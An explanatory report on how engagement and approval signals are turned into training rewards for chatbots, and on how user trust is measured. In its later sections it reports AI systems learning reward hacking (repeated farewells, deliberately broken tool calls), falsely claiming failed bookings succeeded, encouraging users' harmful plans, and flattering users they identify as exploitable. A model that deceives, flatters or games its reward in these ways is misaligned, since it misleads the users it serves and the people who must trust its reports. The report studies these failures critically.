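# How engagement optimisation in generative AI affects user trust, and how it is audited

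## What engagement optimisation and user trust mean for generative AI

Engagement optimisation means training, selecting or designing a system to raise measures of how much people use it. Social media companies have done this to their feeds for years. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images or video on request, provide similar records of use, such as how long a conversation ran, whether the user came back the next day, and whether they tapped a heart under a reply. A company can use those records to change the system. A chatbot generates the answers users read, so optimising it for engagement is directly relevant to whether they should believe those answers.

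ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), and many of their requests are personal. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports from OpenAI's data that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer ChatGPT requests and that advice overtook writing. Users can judge a tidier email immediately, but they can't judge advice on whether to leave a job, at least for a while, so a rating they give that advice at the end of the chat mostly records how the answer felt.

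### How a chatbot is made, and where engagement gets in

A company first pre-trains a language model on a huge body of text, which teaches it to continue a passage plausibly. Post-training then turns the model into a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the post-training steps for ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses that people or existing models wrote. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training algorithm makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

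People can't rate millions of responses by hand, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. In the common recipe, annotators see two responses to the same conversation and pick the better one. The reward model r gives each response a score, and its training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the conversation so far, y₁ the response the annotator chose and y₂ the one they rejected. The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the annotator prefers y₁. If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points higher, that probability is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores that response 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

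The formula does not define "better". *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses this same loss for Meta's social chat characters, with annotators ranking responses by how engaging they were. Another team could ask annotators to rank responses by accuracy without changing the formula. Developers can also train a model without annotators, using yes-or-no records from real users, to predict whether a user will react to a reply with a heart or send another message.

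Engagement can influence a model most directly through the training reward. Companies usually combine several rewards. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the response, and it notes that the rewards' relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Adding a reward for how much people use the model, or increasing that reward's weight, therefore changes how the model behaves.

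A company can also optimise for engagement through its choice of which version to release. Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the results. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A company that runs these tests on a dozen updates, and each time keeps the version people used more, has optimised for engagement even if the training reward never included a measure of use.

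Product design can also increase or reduce engagement. It covers everything around the model, such as reminders, memory of earlier chats and the order of items in a feed. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced pop-ups that suggest a break during long sessions. An outsider who notices that a chatbot ends every reply with a question usually can't tell whether this came from the reward, the choice between versions or an instruction from the product team.

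### Engagement, approval and novelty

An engagement signal records use, such as a user sending another message. Meta's version, described in Nie and colleagues, counts whether the user continues within ten minutes of a reply. An approval signal is a user's rating of a response, such as a thumbs-up. A novelty signal rewards output for being new to the user or different from earlier output. For example, a video feed is rewarded when someone who has only watched cooking clips enjoys one on carpentry. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a similar reward at Pinterest for uses of the site that go beyond a person's established interests.

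The same reply can score well on approval but badly on engagement or novelty. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the chatbot gives a short answer that works. The user taps thumbs-up and closes the app. Approval is high, but engagement is nil because the conversation ended, and novelty is low because thousands of other people have received much the same answer. A chattier reply that first asked about the party where the wine was spilled might have raised engagement by drawing four more messages, but earned a thumbs-down because the stain had set by then.

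*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the heart reaction in Meta's AI assistant and found that people often use it to end a conversation warmly. A reply that earns this kind of heart counts as a failure under the ten-minute measure.

The two kinds of signal agree better over longer periods. Retention is the share of users still active a given number of days after first use, and Han and colleagues counted a user as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14. The odds of retention were 8% higher when the proportion of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, and 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-up. This is a weak association, since ten points is a very large difference when only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. People who already like a chatbot also probably both rate it and return to it.

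The meaning of an engagement signal also depends on the setting. According to *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025), conversation length is a reasonable indicator for casual chat, but signs that the user is expressing feelings and recognising the problem are better indicators for emotional support. Long conversations can also be bad ones; in the chat logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would run more than twice as long.

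### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Trust is a user's belief that a system is reliable and acts in their interest, while reliance is acting on its output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. Either can occur without the other. A patient may believe a chatbot's reading of a blood test and still do what the doctor says, and an employee may distrust a tool but use it all day because the job requires it.

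Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, give the stricter definition from research on automation, in which trust is calibrated, or warranted, when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The cause matters for engagement optimisation because a user might trust an excellent chatbot for its charm. That trust would match the chatbot's reliability only by luck, and it would not fall if the answers got worse. Researchers typically test for calibration by making a system more or less trustworthy and checking whether people's reliance on it changes accordingly.

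More trust is good only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. If a person answers 70% of a set of questions correctly alone and a chatbot answers 60% correctly, following the chatbot every time lowers the person's accuracy to 60%. Anything that makes them more inclined to follow it, regardless of whether it is right, lowers their accuracy. If the two figures were reversed, the same extra trust would help. A survey showing that a redesign raised trust is therefore hard to interpret without also measuring how the redesign changed the accuracy of users' answers.

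Researchers measure this in roughly three ways, and the results aren't interchangeable. Survey scales ask people how much they trust a system or how confident they feel in it. Surveys are cheap and capture what people believe. But Raees and Papangelis point out that people can give a system a high score simply because it agrees with them, which doesn't show that they use its advice well.

Advice-taking tasks get at behaviour. In the usual design, which 20 of the 22 experiments used, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. The crude measures are how often the final answer agrees with the AI and how often the participant switches after seeing the advice. Neither takes account of whether the advice was right. Two newer measures do:

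- Relative AI reliance looks at the cases where the participant started out wrong and the AI was right, and measures how often the participant came round.
- Relative self-reliance looks at the cases where the participant started out right and the AI was wrong, and measures how often the participant held firm.

A person who copies the AI's answers to all of 100 questions, of which the AI gets 80 right, has 80% accuracy and perfect relative AI reliance. Their relative self-reliance is zero, because they gave up every correct answer that the AI contradicted. Average final scores can hide both over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants or crowd workers, seven only simulated the AI, and few followed how reliance develops over time. The results may therefore not carry over to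 a person who has talked to the same companion character every night for months.

The remaining measure is continued use. OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back because ChatGPT is useful. That must often be true, but people also return out of habit or loneliness, or because the alternative costs money. Continued use is therefore the weakest evidence of trust among these measures, though it is the only one that companies can collect for every user without asking them anything.

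A more basic difficulty is that calibration needs a right answer to compare against, and much personal advice doesn't have a clear one. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker whose app correctly recommends the shorter of two paths. A storm breaks, the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips and hits their head. It is unclear whether the hiker's trust was misplaced, because the app was right about distance but distance was perhaps the wrong thing to ask about. Benk and Sokol add that an AI system may change what its user wants while advising them, which also changes the benchmark for judging it.

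Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose another standard for such cases. They argue that mentors and therapists earn trust by being willing to tell people things they don't want to hear, and that a system should be judged by later outcomes such as regret or progress towards a goal. A thumbs-up can't record those outcomes, and may even favour conversations that make them worse. In ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found above-average approval for conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Later outcomes are hard to use in practice because they arrive slowly and a company has to follow up with people to learn about them.

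### Content quality

Content quality here means accuracy, usefulness and variety. Accuracy is agreement with the facts. Usefulness is whether the output helps with what the person came for, so it depends on the person. Variety is how much outputs differ from one another, within one user's history or across many users, so nobody can judge it from a single reply. Meta's annotators, for instance, regularly checked for "templated" responses, which are patterns or phrases that recur across replies and conversations. How much variety is desirable depends on the task. A chatbot should vary its bedtime stories, for example, but give consistent answers about a drug dose.

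With generated video, the worry is more about volume. Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, reports that in a count of 10,742 videos, the video-software company Kapwing classed 59% of what TikTok showed to new accounts as AI-generated junk, three times the rate on YouTube Shorts. "Junk" is a judgement, and someone else might classify some videos differently. New accounts are still informative because the feed has had little chance to adapt to the user's tastes.

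### Companions, assistants and feeds

How hard a company pushes for engagement depends partly on what it sells. Companion and social chat apps such as Replika and Character.ai sell the conversation itself. Nie and colleagues explicitly aim to improve the breadth and depth of user engagement.

General assistants are supposed to help users get something done, and OpenAI says that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) pledges not to optimise for time spent. The same post announced tests of advertising on the free and cheapest paid tiers and promised that ads would not influence answers. By October 2026 the company was adding a new visual ad format. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model to put accuracy before profit if its maker trained it to bring in advertising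 revenue. This argument concerns incentives and doesn't show that anyone has altered an answer to serve advertisers. OpenAI's pledge on time spent also doesn't cover return visits. Anderson and colleagues observe that retention targets and usage-based pricing reward continued interaction even when a user would be better off with less.

Feeds of generated media are the generative AI products closest to social media, where time spent is a standard measure of performance. Social Media Today, for example, relays a 20% rise in time spent on Threads as a performance improvement. Meta added a feed of AI-generated video called Vibes to its AI app in September 2025. OpenAI ran a similar feed in its Sora app, which is no longer available as of 26 April 2026. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists views, likes, comments and remixes among the signals that could be used to decide what a person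 saw. The feed's stated aim was to favour active creation over passive scrolling.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a company keeps to aims like these. Independent auditors typically have only black-box access, which means they can try inputs and observe outputs but can't see the system's workings (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*). In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run accounts that pose as users and record what the system does. In log analysis, they study records of real conversations, such as the 1.5 million from Claude.ai that Sharma and colleagues examined.

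## How engagement signals become training targets

Companies rarely publish how they turn records of use into a reward. Two accounts, published by the chat app Chai in 2023 and by Meta in 2025, give enough detail to follow the process from a user's behaviour to a changed reply. Chai rewarded replies that kept people talking, while Meta rewarded replies that people marked with a heart. The two rewards changed the chatbots' behaviour in nearly opposite ways.

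### Chai and the reply that gets a reply

Chai's users talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wanted to make these chatbots more engaging without hiring annotators, who are slow and expensive and struggle to judge how engaging a reply is. The app already collected plenty of evidence from users. In a blog post about the same work, Chai Research counted over 70 million replies a day. Users asked for a new version of about 20% of them, producing some 14 million "retry" signals daily.

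The study relied mainly on these measures:

- Mean conversation length is the average number of messages a user sends per conversation. For a set of conversations D, it is (1/|D|) Σ |C|, where |C| is the number of user messages in conversation C.
- Retry rate is the share of the chatbot's replies that users asked it to regenerate at least once.
- Day-30 retention counts a new user as retained if they send at least one message on day 30.

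Chai's "north star metric" was retention, but measuring it means giving thousands of new users a possibly bad chatbot for a month. Chai used conversation length as a proxy because testing it takes about twelve hours.

A few very long conversations can distort the average conversation length. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations lasted ten messages or fewer, but one in a thousand ran past 5,000. Irvine and colleagues therefore averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages. This makes the average more stable, but a conversation that grows from 90 messages to 110 drops out of the average and usually lowers it. The limit also excludes the very long conversations, which are arguably the most worrying.

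To train a reward model, Chai needed a label for every reply. Its rule was that a reply is engaging if the user sends at least K more messages after it. For the i-th reply in a conversation with N replies, the label is

yᵢ = 1 if N − i ≥ K, and 0 otherwise.

With K = 2 and ten replies, the first eight get a 1 and the last two get a 0. The rule doesn't account for why the user stopped, so someone whose bus arrived produces the same label as someone who was bored. Some of that noise averages out over millions of conversations, but a reply that settles the user's question or wishes them goodnight tends to come last because the conversation is finished, and it will regularly get a 0.

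The reward model learned to estimate the probability that yᵢ = 1, given the reply and the conversation before it. Irvine and colleagues mostly built it from GPT-2, a small language model that was already old in 2023. They also trained versions on retries, labelling a reply 1 if the user didn't regenerate it, and on both conditions together.

Chai applied the reward through best-of-N selection. Each time a user sends a message, the chatbot writes N candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The chatbot itself never changes. Chai used N = 4. Raising N to 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but it also quadrupled the computation needed to write replies and risked slowing them down. Adding one second to the response time shortened conversations by 3%.

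The paper's abstract reports that, in A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations were up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. The 70% is hard to trace, because the largest gain from adding a reward model that the results section gives as a number is about 51%, and several results still have an "X%" where a figure should be. The retention figure has better support, from a 30-day test that compared a chatbot using each of three reward models with the same chatbot using none.

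| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The table doesn't really support the abstract's claim that longer conversations "translate" into higher retention. The reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, and the one that barely lengthened them raised it twice as much. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points either way, so the second and third rows may not differ, but the gap between the first row and the other two is less likely to be chance. People seem to have come back to a chatbot whose replies they didn't need to redo, even if they didn't talk to it for much longer each time.

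In the study, Chai usually tested a reward model for retention only if it had beaten the previous best on conversation length. A model trained only on retries would normally have failed the length test, even though it was much better at what the company said it wanted.

All these gains are relative, and Irvine and colleagues don't give the starting level of retention. If 10 in 100 new users were still active on day 30, a 30% rise would bring that number to 13. Irvine and colleagues also didn't ask users whether they were glad to have spent the time.

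Chai also tried an approval signal. The app asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star replies had no detectable effect on conversation length (+1.2% ± 2.5 points). One trained to predict replies with three or more stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, so avoiding bad replies worked better than seeking top-rated ones.

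### Meta and the heart

Han and colleagues wanted a signal from users of Meta's AI assistant that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction, though they acknowledge that choosing a signal often starts with "vibes". They considered hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and chose hearts largely because these had the strongest positive association with retention. The association was weak, but it held after controlling for how many prompts users sent on their first day and how much they used image generation.

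They then trained a reward model called P[Love] to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies do, so a model could be right about 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart", without learning anything. They therefore raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% in the training set of one million examples. Each example included up to ten turns of earlier conversation.

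Given one reply that received a heart and one that didn't, P[Love] scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also ran it on replies from ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta had seen in live tests in how often users gave hearts. A company with a predictor like this can estimate how users will react to a new model before any of them see it.

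P[Love] was poor, though, at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. Users gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct, but also to encouragement and warm farewells, and tone was evidently much easier to learn from the data. Han and colleagues concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for tone and style. P[Love] also gave justified refusals low scores, because users seldom heart a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team used a separate reward for safety.

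Meta, unlike Chai, changed the chatbot itself. During training, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and training made the chatbot more likely to produce similar replies. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the original model. Meta trained three versions, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3, the same as safety, in the "aggressive" version.

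In a live A/B test, the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive version 28% more. The absolute increases are small because few replies get hearts. At a base rate of 0.1%, a million prompts would yield 1,000 hearts with the baseline, 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive version. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

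The helpfulness score fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Han and colleagues calculated this score by running a reward model, trained on annotators' choices, on a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't measure how helpful the live users found the replies. The percentages are hard to interpret because the reward model's scores have no natural zero, so only the differences between them are meaningful. The aggressive version averaged 1.28 against the baseline's 1.53. Under the formula from the previous section, that gap of 0.25 corresponds to roughly a 56% chance that an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply. For the moderate version, the chance is about 52%. Safety violations on a set of test prompts also rose slightly, from 11.4% to 12.8% and 12.7% in the two versions.

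### "Bye!"

Training on hearts also made the chatbot say goodbye more often. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of the baseline's messages, 2.0% of the moderate version's and 2.8% of the aggressive version's. Both trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, such as offers of further help at the end of a reply.

The cause was in the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Users often give hearts to mark a warm ending. Training therefore made farewells more likely whether or not the user was leaving. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward goes up without the improvement it was supposed to track. In one example, a user who had just greeted the assistant got a high-scoring reply that thanked them for the chat and wished them a wonderful day. In another, the aggressive version answered several rounds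 of gibberish with repeated cheerful farewells.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the farewells account for little of the 28% gain. The aggressive version sent about 20,800 more "bye" messages per million than the baseline. If each was twice as likely as usual to get a heart, they would have added about 21 hearts, out of a total gain of 280. The rest presumably came from other changes. Han and colleagues found that the main one was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. A team that removed every unnecessary "bye" would still have most of the effect, and what remained would be harder to recognise as a fault.

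A goodbye that earns a heart is a success in Meta's data, but under Chai's rule it is a failure if it is the last reply. Optimising for approval can therefore shorten conversations, so a chatbot trained on user feedback won't always try to keep people talking. Han and colleagues didn't report conversation lengths, so this is an inference from the farewells and the missing questions. Shorter conversations aren't necessarily better for the user either. A person who writes that their day is going badly may want to be asked about it, but in one of the paper's examples the higher-scoring reply left out the closing question and offered a list of resources.

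Han and colleagues suggest giving credit for hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the rewards together. That would probably deal with the goodbyes in reply to gibberish, but it would do less about pleasant replies with errors that annotators miss.

### How solid the numbers are

The significance test behind Meta's results is flawed because Han and colleagues treated each prompt as an independent trial, with a million prompts per version. On that assumption, if the versions were equal, a gap as large as the 9.7% one would arise by chance about 3.4% of the time (p = 0.034), and one as large as the 28% gap around four times in a billion. But Meta assigned users to versions, and a user sends many prompts. Some people heart things constantly and most never do, so a million prompts provide less information than a million separate people would.

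This is a familiar problem in A/B testing. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) distinguishes the unit an experimenter randomises, here the user, from the unit they analyse, here the prompt. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) explains that treating many observations from one user as independent understates the uncertainty. *Confidence intervals for AB-test* (2015) demonstrates this with 500 simulated tests of two identical versions. Treating each display of an item as independent made differences look significant far too often, while treating each user as independent gave almost exactly the right error rate.

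The size of the correction is called the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard approximation for groups of equal size:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

Here B is the number of prompts per user and ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between users. A design effect of 1 means no correction. At the usual 5% level, the 9.7% result stops being significant once the design effect reaches about 1.17, and the 28% result once it reaches about 9.

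Han and colleagues don't report the figures needed to calculate the design effect, but an invented case shows its rough size. Suppose one user in fifty hearts 5% of replies and the rest heart none. That produces the observed average of 0.1%, and ρ is about 0.05. At ten prompts per user the design effect is 1.44, which is enough to make the smaller result statistically insignificant but far too little to do the same to the larger one. The larger result would hold even at fifty prompts per user, where the design effect is about 3.4. The 28% increase is therefore very likely real, while the 9.7% increase could be noise, although it is about what one would expect from less of the same reward. The paper gives a million prompts as a minimum, so the sample may have been larger, which would strengthen the evidence for both results.

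Chai's conversation-length tests may share the weakness, because Chai also assigned users to versions and then averaged over conversations. Its retention figures don't have it, because each user counts once. Nie and colleagues, the Meta team behind the company's social chat characters, avoided the problem by adding up each user's activity over the test week and then calculating the uncertainty from those totals.

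### Accounts from 2026

By early 2025 Nie and colleagues had built reward models that predicted whether a user would continue, react with a heart or tap thumbs-up, but they judged all of them too easy to exploit to serve as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. One reason was again the ending problem. Users tend to give a thumbs-up as they leave, when the chatbot is being flattering, and Nie and colleagues linked this to the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Users also skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so the reward model learns to prefer a wordy answer over a useful question. Reward models also relied on shortcuts, such as scoring a conversation by whether it was romantic role-play.

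They settled on a more indirect method. Annotators' rankings of which reply was more engaging supplied the main reward, and predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only helped to choose examples for the chatbot to imitate. Engagement was still the goal. In week-long A/B tests, the best version for "breadth" (roughly the share of days on which users were active) raised it by 8.8%, and the best version for "depth" (roughly how much the active users did) raised it by 19.4%.

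Models can also be over-optimised for annotators' rankings. The reward model preferred replies from Nie and colleagues' twelfth version to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. When the twelfth version went live, breadth didn't change and depth fell by 2.9%, slightly more than the margin of error. In response, the team set a rule that the reward model's preference for a new version should stay below 65%.

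Their own results fit that rule poorly. The eleventh and fourteenth versions both exceeded 65% on real users' conversations and did very well live. They also scored above 57% on the internal conversations, whereas the failed version's two scores disagreed. With only one clear failure, nobody can say where the danger threshold is.

Some of the drift came from the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, rather than from the reward. When Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that they couldn't affect the reward, the chatbot's average use of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps.

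MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the role-play app Talkie, reports using behavioural signals more directly. It trained M2-her, a role-play model released in January 2026, on how users regenerate replies and how long they stay engaged. By its account, session duration predicts satisfaction well, and better than the number of turns does. That is a reason for caution about Chai's measure, although MiniMax doesn't publish the data behind the claim. It also found that this kind of training overfits quickly, often by the second pass through the data. It filters out signals attached to poor-quality replies and stops training when the model's output starts to become less varied.

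MiniMax raises another problem with A/B tests for companion apps. Long-standing users have habits built around a particular character, and a new model changes how that character talks, so even a better model can feel wrong to them. A one-week test on existing users therefore partly measures how much they dislike change.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the fastest loop on record, in which the company Cursor retrains its coding model on live users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.3% more likely to survive in the user's code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Edit survival is a much closer measure of usefulness than whether a user continues a conversation.

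Cursor also encountered reward hacking. It at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Meta's heart reward made questions rarer and Cursor's reward made them too common, but neither change depended on whether the user needed to be asked.

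Jackson and colleagues are fairly relaxed about reward hacking. They argue that real users with work to do don't tolerate it, so each hack becomes something like a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. Their argument depends mostly on that condition, which is most plausible for code, because a programmer can run it and it fails visibly. Someone asking a chatbot whether to forgive their sister has no such test, and may well send a heart for an answer that serves them badly.

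All of these accounts come from companies describing their own products, and most concern social chat or role-play. Much less is public about general assistants, apart from OpenAI's disclosure that it once added a reward based on thumbs-up ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a related gap in research on character training, which fine-tunes a model towards a particular personality. As of 2026, researchers don't know the main trade-offs of this training, and they would need to know them to understand how companies change their models to maximise engagement.

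## Why training on user feedback can teach flattery and deception

A thumbs-up records how a reply seemed to the user when they tapped it, and training makes similar replies more common whatever the reason for the tap. The training algorithm receives only the rating, so it can't distinguish a comforting falsehood from a correct answer that users like just as much, and it makes both more common.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why ratings don't always reflect users' interests. People like replies that support what they already think, and they rate a reply before they see its consequences. They often can't see what the chatbot did, such as whether a booking went through. A few may reward harmful replies on purpose, to steer the model.

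Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human ratings makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version, a trained model gives reply y to prompt x with probability

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Here π₀ is the model before training, r is the reward, β is how strongly training favours high rewards, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief, and before training the model agrees 20% of the time and otherwise corrects the user. If replies that agree all score one point higher than replies that correct the user, and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e (about 2.7), so the model agrees 40% of the time. With β at 2, it agrees 65% of the time. If the correcting replies score higher, the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

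If a model agrees only 0.1% of the time, one round of training with β at 1 raises that to just 0.27%. But a company that retrains on fresh feedback repeats the multiplication each time. After seven rounds in total, with the same one-point reward gap, the model would agree about 52% of the time. Good behaviour at the start therefore offers limited protection against a reward that consistently favours something else.

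### The experiment

Williams and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chatbot from Meta that is far weaker than current models. In each round, the chatbot held conversations with simulated users, and another language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot on these conversations with KTO, a method that learns from single good and bad examples instead of comparisons. The updated chatbot held the next round of conversations, and the process repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

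There were four settings, and at first every simulated user gave feedback that the chatbot could exploit:

- In therapy talk, users wanted to do something harmful, such as drink, gamble or steal, and gave high ratings to a chatbot that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them. When a pharmacist with a lottery habit considered selling medicine from work, it praised the plan and advised her on how to avoid notice.
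- In booking assistance, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In action advice, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
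- In political questions, the user's wording revealed their opinion. The chatbot was already fairly agreeable, and it learned to endorse even extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one about three times the size of Llama, developed it too. Some of it carried over to other settings, and a chatbot trained only on action advice lied about bookings.

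The booking result shows most clearly how feedback can teach deception as well as flattery. Training made false confirmations more common because they pleased the user, while honest reports of the error annoyed them. This can happen without the model intending to deceive. Williams and colleagues asked one trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying, and it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, about a man addicted to methamphetamine, it also wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back". This is weak evidence of a motive, because the prompt pressed the model hard to explain itself and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

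### Targeting a few users

Most people don't want a therapist to encourage their gambling, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom gave harmful encouragement low ratings. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify them from notes at the start of each conversation, which described exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

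A hypothetical example shows how a chatbot can get more reward by flattering only some users. Suppose it has 10,000 users, of whom 200 are exploitable. Compared with an honest reply, flattery gains one point of reward with an exploitable user and loses one point with anyone else. Flattering everyone gains 200 points and loses 9,800. If the chatbot instead flatters only the users it classifies as exploitable, and correctly identifies 150 of the 200, it gains 150 points. It then scores higher than it would by being honest with everyone, as long as it mistakenly flatters fewer than 150 of the other 9,800 users, or about 1.5%. If it mistakenly flatters 1% of them, it loses 98 points, for a net gain of 52.

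In general, targeted flattery pays when

p · h · g > (1 − p) · f · l

where p is the share of exploitable users, h the share of them that the chatbot recognises, f the share of other users it mistakes for them, g the gain from flattering an exploitable user and l the loss from flattering anyone else. At 2%, with equal gains and losses, f has to be less than about one forty-ninth of h. If the gain is five times the loss, the chatbot in the example can mistake up to 7.7% of the other users.

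These limits are tight, and Williams and colleagues report one case in which the chatbot wouldn't have met them. They gave exploitable users and other users identical opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies. With equal numbers of each, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others. At those rates, again assuming equal gains and losses, targeting breaks even when 21% of users are exploitable. If 2% were exploitable, targeting would lose 1,810 points per 10,000 users. Further training would then presumably make the chatbot more selective or more honest. Williams and colleagues also expected the rates to depend on the proportion of exploitable users.

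The 2% result therefore depends on good clues about who is exploitable, but those clues don't have to mention gullibility. In another version, with equal numbers of exploitable and other users, the exploitable users' notes mentioned red things and the others' mentioned blue things. The chatbot learned to target the users with red in their notes, and learned this faster than when the notes described them as gullible. A commercial chatbot that remembers months of conversations has much better clues about its users than a favourite colour.

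### When the clues are poor

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when a model can't identify which users want validation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to be empathetic, using the emotional reactions of simulated users as the reward. The training runs differed only in the share of simulated users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers then tested each model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault.

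Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. This figure rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in the training mixture, and didn't change when there were none. The model still distinguished between at-fault and blameless posters as well as before, but it became more likely to side with both. At-fault posters who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong hardly fared better, with an increase of 11 points compared with 13 for those who made no request.

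When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model learned to treat users differently depending on that goal. It sided with users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else.

The break-even formula helps to explain the difference. A chatbot that can't distinguish its users has to flatter all of them or none, and if it flatters all of them, h and f are both 1. In the standard training setup, 24.6% of users want validation. Flattering everyone then increases the total reward if the chatbot loses less than about a third as much reward with each of the other users as it gains with each validation-seeker. The loss was probably small here, because the model rarely challenged anyone during training and so had few chances to be rewarded for it. Hiding information about users from a model may therefore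 prevent it from targeting some of them, but make it flatter people who asked for the truth too.

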